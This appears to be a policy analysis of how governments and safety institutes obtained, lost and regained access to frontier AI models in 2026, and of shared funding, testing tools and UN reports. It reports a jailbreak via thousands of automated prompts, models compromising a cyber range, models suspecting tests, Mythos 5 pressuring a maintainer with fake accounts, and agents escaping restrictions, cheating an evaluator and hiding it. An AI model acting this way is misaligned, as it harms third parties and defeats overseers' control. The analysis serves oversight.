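| Briefing | The developer's account, and answers to questions | What the developer found and plans to do | Whether the developer's tests were sound |
| Ordinary use | The model with its safeguards on | How hard the safeguards are to break | What the model could do without them |
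| Reduced safeguards | A version that refuses little or nothing | How capable the model is at dangerous tasks | Why it behaves as it does |
| Deeper technical access | Earlier versions, or readings of the model's internal activity | Whether the model hides something or suspects a test | How it will behave over months of real use |

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, received only a briefing from Anthropic in April 2026, which gave it useful insight into how Mythos worked but no chance to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. An agency in this position can still warn hospitals and power companies to repair their software faster, but it has to trust a company that is also selling a product. Some critics thought Anthropic was restricting Mythos as a marketing ploy, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains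 access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*, and a briefing isn't enough to determine whether they were right.

Testers can find out through ordinary use how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four experts at the British institute asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A government can use a figure like that to estimate how long the safeguards would delay a skilled attacker.

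Some developers sell the same model with different safeguards. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser restrictions, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A government that can use only Fable is therefore testing the restrictions as much as the model.

The British institute needed a model version without safeguards for one of its recent tests. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the American security firm SpecterOps, without deliberately leaving a way in. Its only instruction to the models was to take control of the Windows systems in the company's research division. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run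 took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* gives a time of just over five hours, probably for the fastest run, and says the network took five months to design and build.

The result does not show that an ordinary customer could get the same help from the models. The network also had no human defenders, ran with an important Windows protection switched off, and contained a router fault that gave the models an easier start than the testers intended. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. To estimate the danger to the public, a government needs both this kind of test and one with the safeguards on.

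Deeper access helps researchers study a model's motives and honesty. Working with Anthropic, the AI Security Institute tested pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage safety research. Companies increasingly use their models to do such research, and a model that deliberately did it badly could make its successors less safe.

Anthropic can go further because it can examine its models' internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, it used tools that turn parts of this activity into something an investigator can read. In 43 per cent of the test transcripts, the readings connected the model's belief that it was being tested to a choice it made, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). An outside tester without these tools sees only what a model writes and does, so it can miss a suspicion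 of being tested that the model never expresses. As cheema complains, Anthropic published little about how such suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A foreign institute with the same tools could have investigated this itself.

Time also limits what testers can learn. Anthropic ran a 24-hour review before using Mythos more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only in later use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Access before a launch can also come late. Inc. Russia reports that Britain's AI Security Institute warned the prime minister in a November 2026 letter that companies use their best models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. An agreement that promises access "before release" does not cover models that are never released.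 The AI Security Institute has suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's development, which would require much earlier access.

### April to June: who had Mythos, and who lost it

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model to 12 large American companies and about 40 other organisations to find and repair software flaws through its Project Glasswing programme. The British institute also received the model and found it a significant advance on earlier ones. The institute had estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did substantially better than that trend predicted, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

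The evidence that most European agencies lacked access comes largely from interviews. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was even in talks with Anthropic. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would not comment. According to The Decoder, the European Commission did not answer when Politico asked whether its AI Office had received the model.

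In its first official announcement, on 1 June, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic had offered ENISA access. The two sides still had to agree on the terms, including how much access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). Access to its systems is a serious question for any government, because when an agency uses a company's model to search its own software for flaws, the company's machines may process that software and the list of its weaknesses.

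Canada announced its access the next day. Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government had joined Project Glasswing and could use Mythos through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries at the time. Solomon said the purpose was to protect Canadian institutions, and he mentioned the cyber centre but not the Canadian institute. This kind of access helps a country repair its own systems, but it does not necessarily allow its researchers to study how dangerous the model is or publish what they find.

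Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* attributes this account to the company's statement and a US official who confirmed the letter.

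The reasons for the order are less certain. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable, and press reports traced the discovery to researchers at Amazon. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, and that no developer could release a new model under this standard.

A week later, some early users still had Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, identifies two of them, the American companies Dragos and Cisco. ENISA probably had no working access to lose, although the article's summary says the order cut it off. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of argument, after the offer in May, over what ENISA would be allowed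 to do. The American restrictions then complicated those talks, which seems to have delayed the EU's access.

It is harder to establish whether Canada kept its access. BetaKit reported that Canada had received Mythos Preview, so the wording of the order did not clearly apply to it. Two American companies kept the Preview, but that is weak evidence that a foreign government did, and neither Ottawa nor Anthropic seems to have said publicly whether Canada still had access.

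Washington eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

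The legal ban on foreigners therefore lasted 18 days. Fable could go back on general sale, but Mythos had never been sold that way, and a foreign agency could still use it only if Anthropic chose to give it access. Bloomberg describes foreign institutions' access to Mythos as still unresolved after the restrictions eased. The British institute, at least, had access to Mythos 5 and identified an accident in its tests of that model in July.

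The settlement also gave Washington more influence over Anthropic's future models. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the company agreed to work with US authorities on security measures for those models, and the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. After that, a White House request carried an implied threat of renewed controls, even if it had no legal force.

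### September to December: Britain's turn

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, then wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model. If that was accurate, Canada did not have it at launch either.

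The EU's access briefly improved. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but not Mythos 5.1. La Gazette France's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* reports that ENISA already had access to OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra.

Around 25 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays the report, which attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior US official told Politico that this was "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy did not always prevent British testing before release, since the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before it launched only weeks earlier. Perhaps American authorities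 had already finished reviewing that model.

On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models. The Indian Express points out that Narayan spoke of working to "retain" access, and that ministers have never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, describes the announcement as the reversal of an American policy. The 17 days between the two reports are therefore only a rough measure of the interruption, which had already begun by 1 September for Anthropic's strongest model.

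Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so the speech did not prove that those two companies were sharing their new models again.

Later publications give better evidence. The results from Zero Energy show that the institute had versions of OpenAI's models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the British institute (AISI), covered tests on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. So Anthropic had resumed giving the institute access too, at least to this model. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes from pre-release tests that many of the properties that help people supervise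 AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. The institute could not have followed that trend as closely if it had seen each model only after its launch.

### Why Britain recovered its access

The institute's expertise gives developers a practical reason to cooperate. It finds flaws and reports them to the companies, which try to fix them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* claims that the institute's findings help companies decide how to release their models. The Decoder argues that Britain did better than the EU in April because it had more than 100 technical staff and good relationships with developers, while the EU's AI Office struggled to hire. This is a convincing explanation for April, but expertise does not explain why the institute lost access in September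 and regained it in October, since it was just as skilled in both months.

The institute did change its cyber testing after AI agents acted against real people outside the exercise, in tests that came to light in July. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring its tests as they ran. On 1 October, less than two weeks before Narayan's speech, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume.

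The timing suggests a connection, but there is no public evidence that the accident caused the dispute or that the repairs ended it. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra during the pause. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from all foreign organisations, not only the one that had the accident.

Lobbying fits the dates better. In ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan credits several weeks of work with the US government and the developers, including at King Charles's gathering of AI companies in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. The Telegraph also reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit. But as a minister, Narayan has an interest in presenting the result as a diplomatic success, and the White House has not publicly explained its decision.

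Narayan also spoke of a long relationship with the United States built on trust. That relationship did not protect Britain from the restriction in September, though it may have helped ministers reach the right people afterwards. The restriction may also have partly ended by itself. The White House had reportedly asked companies to wait for an American review, so the British institute could have received some models because the review was over.

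Britain probably got access for several of these reasons. Developers had reasons to want British tests, and British ministers had the connections to ask Washington to allow them. Most partner states are weaker on both counts. Canada has close intelligence ties with the United States but a much smaller testing institute, and Kenya has neither. Neither country could expect to gain access through a royal reception for AI executives.

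### The host state's reasons for caution

The US government had legitimate reasons to restrict these models. It was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse them, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Each additional tester also gives spies another target. If a model can find flaws in American power stations or military networks, the government has good reason to want to learn about them before anyone else, including its allies.

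The accident in Britain is another reason for caution. A foreign institute using a model with the safeguards turned off can cause harm well beyond its own computers, and the host state may have to deal with the consequences. But American companies have had similar accidents, so the British one is a better argument for security standards that apply to all testers than for excluding foreign ones.

The June order was much broader than these concerns required. It did not distinguish between an anonymous customer and an allied government's laboratory, and it even barred Anthropic's own foreign employees. If Sacks described the aim correctly, the government wanted to make Anthropic repair Fable, and foreign testers lost access because of a dispute they had no part in.

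A short American review before allies receive a model is easier to defend. It lets the United States protect its own systems first and delays the foreign institute by only a few days. But if the review lasts until the launch, the institute cannot influence how the developer releases the model, and its government learns of the risks at the same time as the public.

### Remedies for lost access

A state that wants more dependable access can try several remedies, and each mainly deals with a different part of the chain.

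| Remedy | If the developer refuses | If the host state forbids access |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contract | Helps if the company has made a firm promise | Does not help |
| Treaty with the host state | Helps only if the host state can compel the developer | Helps, unless a security exception applies |
| EU AI Act | Can compel access to models within its scope | Leaves the developer facing two conflicting laws |
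| Testing inside the host state | Does not help | Helps if the ban depends on place and not nationality |
| Open-weight models | Avoid the problem, but are not the model in question | Avoid the problem once the institute has a copy |

#### Voluntary contracts

Britain relies on voluntary agreements with the major developers. These are quick to make, and companies can offer more under them than any law would require. In May 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. Such agreements would be more useful if they specified how many days before launch the institute would receive a model, and whether it would get a version with reduced safeguards.

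They should also require the company to explain a refusal. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic gave the British institute no explanation when it withheld the new Mythos. Without an explanation, ministers cannot tell whether to complain to the company or to its government.

Working with several developers reduces the damage if one of them refuses access. Britain had access to GPT-6 Astra when it did not have Mythos 5.1, and ENISA could use OpenAI's models during its long negotiations with Anthropic. This does not help if the host state acts against all developers at once, and no contract can require a company to break its own country's law.

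#### Promises from the host state

A treaty could address that weakness by committing the United States not to block allied testers. The memoranda between institutes are not legally binding, and declarations that call for evaluators to have access do not bind the United States either. A full treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, and it would probably contain an exception for national security, which was the justification for the June order.

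The US government could make a more modest but perhaps more valuable promise about procedure. It could agree to finish its review of a new model within, say, two weeks, warn allied institutes before cutting off their access, and exempt named institutes from general export orders. It could put that exemption into its own regulations without a treaty. A future administration could remove it, but the British institute would know the rules until then.

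#### The EU's legal powers

The EU has the strongest legal claim to access. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it is obeying the law, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may ask for access through the company's API or by deeper technical means, including the source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, which could help with its shortage of staff. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these enforcement powers from 2 August 2026.

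The Act was of little help with Mythos in April, partly because of the date and partly because the model was not on the European market. Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the Act, told Politico that the EU was sidelined because of the model's absence from the market. There is some room to argue about whether it was absent. The Decoder notes that EU guidelines treat even a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there. The Commission said that month that it was examining the legal implications.

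The Commission may also be able to get access to a restricted model through its public version. If Fable and Mythos share one underlying model and Fable is sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that its powers cover that model, with or without the safeguards. Anthropic might answer that the Act covers only what the company sells in Europe. Either way, the Commission would be demanding access only after a launch.

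So far, the EU seems to have preferred negotiation. More than a month after its enforcement powers were due to begin, the Commission credited ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. That access did not include the newest version. The powers may still have helped, since a company negotiates differently with an authority that can fine it. But if the United States forbade a developer to share a model and the EU demanded it, the developer would have to break one of the laws or leave the European market.

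#### Testing inside the host state

A foreign institute can also send its testers to the developer's country. The British institute planned its San Francisco office partly to work more closely with American companies, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. If the host state's main fear is files leaving the country, testing on secure American premises could address that fear.

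Such an office would not have avoided the June order. The order applied to "all foreign persons" as well as all destinations, as Mondaq's *Export Controls On Software, Transfers In The Cloud, And Artificial Intelligence* explains, so it would have covered British staff in California as well as those in London. Hiring Americans might help, but they would still be working for a foreign government.

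The US centre could instead run a partner's tests and send back the results. This would keep the model under American control, and even a state with very few testers could use the arrangement. But the partner would have to reveal its test questions and trust the centre to run them properly. It also could not follow up a strange answer without asking for another run.

#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models give a partner state the most independence. Once an institute downloads one, no government or company can take it back, and the institute's researchers can freely remove the safeguards or study the model's internal activity. They can practise all the methods they would need for a closed model. They also learn what criminals can already do, because criminals can download the same files.

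But institutes cannot learn what the newest closed model can do by testing an open one. In June, Anthropic expected models as powerful as Mythos to be widely available from other providers within six to 12 months, according to Global News. Even if one of those models were open, an institute that waited for it would miss most of the period when advance warning was useful. Practice with open models would mainly help later, if a developer offered the institute a closed model at short notice and its staff already knew how to test it.

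## Shared funding, tools, training and scientific reports

To practise testing open-weight models, a government needs staff, testing software and money for computing. Few partner states can supply all of this alone, so some have joined funds and programmes that a better-equipped state organises, and many more rely on free software and scientific reports. Some of these arrangements help a partner do more by itself afterwards, while others provide something useful, such as a paper or a program, without much changing the partner's own abilities.

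### The Alignment Project: who pays and who wins

The British institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Britain contributes to the fund through the institute and two research agencies, Australia through its own institute, and Canada through its institute and CIFAR, a research organisation supported by Canadian governments and private donors. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several charities and investors also take part.

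Applicants first send a short expression of interest. Research sponsors from the British institute judge it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's capacity and "actionability", meaning whether others could use the result. The sponsors then spend about three weeks helping shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets. A separate panel reviews the full proposals without the sponsors, and a selection board makes the decision. Some funders may also apply their own scoring, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

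The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute's staff did most of the selecting, using short proposals to choose a shortlist of 101. The roughly 700 teams they turned down got no individual feedback. The shortlisted teams got three weeks of expert help, and 60 of them won grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. For a researcher in a country with no AI safety community, the help might have been more useful than the money.

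The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. They include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a team at Stanford that wants to make the results of training more predictable. In Germany, the ELLIS Institute (2026) won enough to employ five researchers full-time for two years to study how models detect that someone is testing them. The British government pays for this work and no German public body backs the fund, so researchers can win funding even if their country does not contribute.

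Chance would produce much of the drop from 42 countries to eight, even without a bias towards rich countries. The overall success rate was about 7.5 per cent, so a country that sent in five applications as good as everyone else's had only about a one in three chance of winning anything (1 − 0.925⁵).

The fund's rules are a clearer obstacle. Grants do not cover equipment meant to outlast the project, or training, because the fund expects teams to have the necessary skills already. They can pay a doctoral student for work on the project but not for a whole doctorate. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, so a university has to cover salaries until the money arrives. Applicants with no record of work in the field are less likely to win a grant.

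These rules make sense for a fund meant to produce new alignment methods. Such research is close to the best-shot case, so the money should go to the strongest teams, wherever they are. But the rules also mean that the fund mostly builds technical capacity where it is already strong.

One winner, LawZero, is a non-profit founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the fund's advisory board. The rules require reviewers to consider conflicts of interest from shortlisting onwards. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and a government new to it may not notice them.

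Developer funding raises a similar question, since OpenAI and Anthropic are paying for research into the faults of products like their own. They have good reasons to want that research, but a contributing government should still want some projects that no developer would choose to fund, such as independent checks of companies' safety claims about their models.

### What Canada gets for its money

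Canada's contribution shows that the Alignment Project's funding is not fully pooled between countries. CIFAR committed C$1 million, and four Canadian research teams are each receiving C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. The four grants total C$660,000. If the remaining C$340,000 also goes to grants, it would cover a second year for two of the four projects.

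Canadian money therefore went to Canadian researchers. This makes the contribution easier to defend at home, and it fits the theory that small allies pay more readily when they get a benefit of their own. Canada could have funded the same people without Britain, but the British fund adds computing, advice from the institute's specialists and a selection process that Canada did not have to set up. A state that could not afford its own researchers would get none of these benefits by joining on the same terms.

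In one of the four projects, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta plans to estimate very low rates of dangerous failure in AI models, using statistical tools that other fields already use for rare events. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where Jiang is a fellow, notes that AI researchers seldom use these tools. Every testing body has trouble measuring such rates directly. If a model fails dangerously once in a million answers, a tester who tries a thousand prompts will almost certainly see no such failure. Even three million answers without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about one in a million. A cheaper method would help small institutes most, because they cannot pay for millions of answers.

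The other three projects are about groups of AI agents that work together, about whether retraining can reliably correct a model that has started to misbehave, and about how models learn from data.

Canada funds research on more local questions through its own programme, which CIFAR runs for the Canadian institute. The programme had 16 projects by February 2026, including these four. Two research networks received C$700,000 each, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. One works on AI systems' bias against dialects, and the other on protecting courts from AI-generated content. A 2026 call invited proposals for up to three more, according to Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*. Other governments have little reason to study how forged evidence might get past a Canadian judge, so Canada would probably have to pay for this research in any case.

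The programme builds expertise in universities more than in government. Professors tend to stay longer than officials on short contracts, and they train students. But they cannot easily drop their teaching to test a model that a developer offers for ten days, and few of them have security clearances. To use pre-release access, the Canadian institute also needs its own testers.

### Results, and the second round

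Alignment Project grants normally run for six to 24 months, so projects that began in the spring of 2026 should finish between that autumn and the spring of 2028. The February announcements describe only plans, and it is too early to say whether the fund has produced a method that developers will use.

The winners own what they develop, and the fund gets a free worldwide licence to use it. Each funder can set its own conditions on publication, so whether outsiders can read the results depends partly on who paid. Projects backed by venture capital may have to keep commercially sensitive findings private.

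The fund's future is less certain than it seemed after the first round. In February, the British government said a second round would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later announced that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The rules had invited unsuccessful applicants to revise and resubmit their proposals. A university in one of the fund's three contributing countries can probably find other money while it waits, but a new group elsewhere may have to disband.

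Some advisers, such as Cavanaugh and Camilleri, wanted the British institute to leave research funding to others and protect its testing. If it did, Canada and Australia would have to find another organiser. Neither has run a fund of this size for AI safety, and the specialists who now advise the winners work in London.

### What Inspect and the playbook let a small team do

A government that has a copy of a software tool can keep using it after a grant runs out. The British institute released Inspect as open-source software in the spring of 2024. A tester can use it to set up a series of tasks, give them to models from different companies, score the answers and keep a full record of every attempt. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour.

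Building such a system takes a long time even for specialists. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests frontier models, tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own software because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. METR, an American non-profit testing organisation, built its own platform on top of Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, so the software does not depend entirely on one government's staff.

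Inspect still needs other systems around it, so in June 2026 the institute published its Engineering Playbook, which describes the rest of its testing equipment in five layers. A small team can adopt one layer without the others.

| Layer | What the playbook covers | What a small team still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Repeatable tests that work across different companies' models | People who can choose a test, write new ones and read the answers |
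| Isolate | Containment that matches the danger of the test | Separate machines, and someone to watch them |
| Connect | A controlled link to model providers, with records and spending limits | Accounts, money and any special access |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing | Hardware or a cloud contract, and an engineer to maintain it |
| Scale | Hosting for the largest open-weight models | A supercomputer, or the money to rent part of one |

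A ministry with three technical staff could probably manage a modest version of the Evaluate, Connect and Run layers. It could try a ready-made test on the chatbots its hospitals are considering buying and compare the records. The Scale layer is beyond most partner states. Some parts of the system have no code for the playbook to link to, so a team may have to build them from a description.

Running the models is often the smallest expense in testing them. Zero Energy, the British institute's simulated network, took months to build, but ten runs of OpenAI's newest model on it would have cost less than $2,000 at the median price. A partner with free software and a small computing budget can repeat an existing test, but creating a new one takes months of skilled work.

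The Isolate layer is the most dangerous to get wrong. In 2026, agents acted against real targets during tests at both OpenAI and the British institute, which have far more engineers than a new institute. The British accident came to light the month after the playbook appeared, so a team that had copied the June version would have needed the later changes too. The institute promises to keep the playbook up to date, but someone in the partner's office has to read and install the updates. Until it has someone to do this, a small team should leave out tests in which an agent could attack anything real.

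Shared software also makes mistakes harder to notice. If all three teams in the Network's first maths test had used Singapore's original scoring program, they would have agreed on a wrong figure. Institutes that share Inspect can reduce this risk by having a second team write its own scoring code for important results. Writing that code takes more skill than running a ready-made test, and a partner that can do it has gained much more from the software than one that cannot.

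### Training people who then stay

An institute's size depends as much on how long people stay as on how many it trains. If it trains and hires h people a year and loses a share q of its staff each year, its staff numbers settle at N = h/q, where departures equal arrivals. With five recruits a year and 40 per cent of staff leaving, the institute settles at 12 or 13 people. If only 20 per cent leave, it settles at 25.

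Halving the departure rate therefore increases the institute's size as much as doubling its training programme does. It improves the quality of the work more, because the average stay rises from two and a half years to five, and someone who leaves after two and a half years may have spent the first year learning.

Training programmes seldom publish a breakdown of their graduates by country or show how many chose AI safety. In Canada, CIFAR administers C$162.2 million for research chairs to recruit and keep leading AI researchers. In May 2026 it awarded the last of this money to 42 professors at nine universities, bringing the number of chairs to 143, according to The Logic (2026). More than 250 graduate students finish their studies each year at the national AI institutes. CIFAR (2026) reports that many of them go on to work in universities and industry, but it gives neither a breakdown by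 country nor the number who chose AI safety.

In the May awards, CIFAR renewed the chairs of 22 of the 42 professors, so at least those 22 had stayed. The retention rate cannot be calculated without the number who left, and professors with permanent posts are a poor guide to what young testers will do.

The British institute's hiring suggests that interesting work can make up for some of the difference in pay, and so might help keep such testers. The institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who could presumably have earned more by staying there. Its recruitment page, which naturally shows the institute at its best, lists large computing resources, priority access to leading models and talented colleagues. A partner institute that trains people and then has no models for them to study will probably lose them.

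Britain has discussed fellowships and staff exchanges with several partners. These work best when the trainee has a job to return to. Before a trainee leaves, the home institute could agree on a project for the following year and on access to the tools it requires. It could also send two people to the same programme, because someone who returns alone with new methods has nobody to check their work. Requiring trainees to return for a fixed time would also help, though it might put off the strongest candidates.

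In Africa, joint testing has provided some practical training. Four people seem to have represented Kenya in two of the Network's exercises, and they took on more demanding work in the second. The exercises were only five months apart, which is too short a time to prove that the four will stay.

Singapore has done more to bring researchers together. It held international scientific exchanges in April 2025 and May 2026, the second of which produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The updated agenda pays more attention to AI agents and misuse. A small government can use it to choose what to fund without first surveying the whole field, and researchers from nearby countries can meet possible partners at the exchanges. The agenda and exchanges don't replace months of supervised work, so a government that wants testers still has to place people with a team.

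Shared computing helps trained people keep practising. The Alignment Project initially offered up to £5 million of computing, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). Divided equally among 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each. Much of it is Amazon Web Services credit, which is flexible and doesn't require a building or maintenance staff. But researchers lose access to the machines when the credit runs out, and they may have built their whole experiment around one company's systems. A partner state would probably benefit more from a smaller allowance it can count on for five years than from a large one for a single year.

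### Two scientific reports and how they choose their authors

Many governments will not have their own testers for years but must decide what to do about AI in the meantime. Two international reports summarise the research for them.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the first AI summit, which Britain hosted in 2023. Bengio chaired the first version, published in May 2024, and the AI Security Institute coordinated it. About 30 governments, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, have nominated experts to its advisory panel. They comment on drafts, but the chair and a team of independent writers decide the report's content. A government with a single AI specialist can therefore take part and question the writers directly, although most governments have no nominee.

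The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers more countries. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and confirmed its 40 proposed members in February 2026, according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries. The members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for their governments or take instructions from them.

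This independence makes the Panel's findings easier to trust, but it limits what a member's home country gains. A Kenyan member, for example, would not serve to brief the Kenyan government. More than 150 UN member states have no national on the Panel. Governments take part in other ways. Members of the General Assembly attended a briefing on the Panel in June 2026, and all 193 states received its Preliminary Report in July, days before they met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the UN (2026).

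The Preliminary Report states that most countries "lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable 'frontier' models" (quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*). They depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. The report urges governments to invest in expertise, but it cannot provide that expertise itself.

The Panel's co-chair, Maria Ressa, said in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that the Panel also includes a finding only when scientists broadly agree on it. This protects readers who cannot judge which expert is right in a dispute. It also makes the Panel slow to warn of new dangers, since agreement usually comes after the evidence has built up. The Preliminary Report acknowledges that by the time there is enough evidence for a decision, it may be too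 late to act.

Bengio, the other co-chair of the UN Panel, also chaired the first safety report and advises the Alignment Project. He is one of the most respected scientists in the field, and his views are well within its mainstream. But because he has helped lead both efforts, agreement between the safety report and the panel's report gives a ministry less independent confirmation than it may think.

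### What the brief on loss of control offers a small government

On 21 September 2026 the Panel published its first thematic brief, a shorter and quicker format than its main reports, on the escape of OpenAI's agents. Between May and July, agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

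The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability, but it warns that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

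Of the three conditions, the environment is the most practical place for a ministry with few specialists to start. A ministry that wants to use AI agents in its hospitals can do very little about the goals or capabilities that a foreign developer has trained into them. But it can decide which records an agent may open and which passwords it may use, require a person to approve payments, and keep logs that the agent cannot alter. An ordinary cybersecurity team can do most of this without being able to test a frontier model.

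The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reviews how other high-risk fields, such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, manage danger. It mentions incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, as options rather than recommendations. Governments with experienced regulators can choose among these themselves, but others may need more help, because the choice depends on what their own hospitals and power companies already do. The Panel could help them by adding a short guide to the cheapest measures and the order in which to take them.

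Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute the Panel's account of the incident in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the Panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects a well-tested remedy, which is to hold companies liable for the harm they cause. They also criticise the Panel for a lack of openness about how it works.

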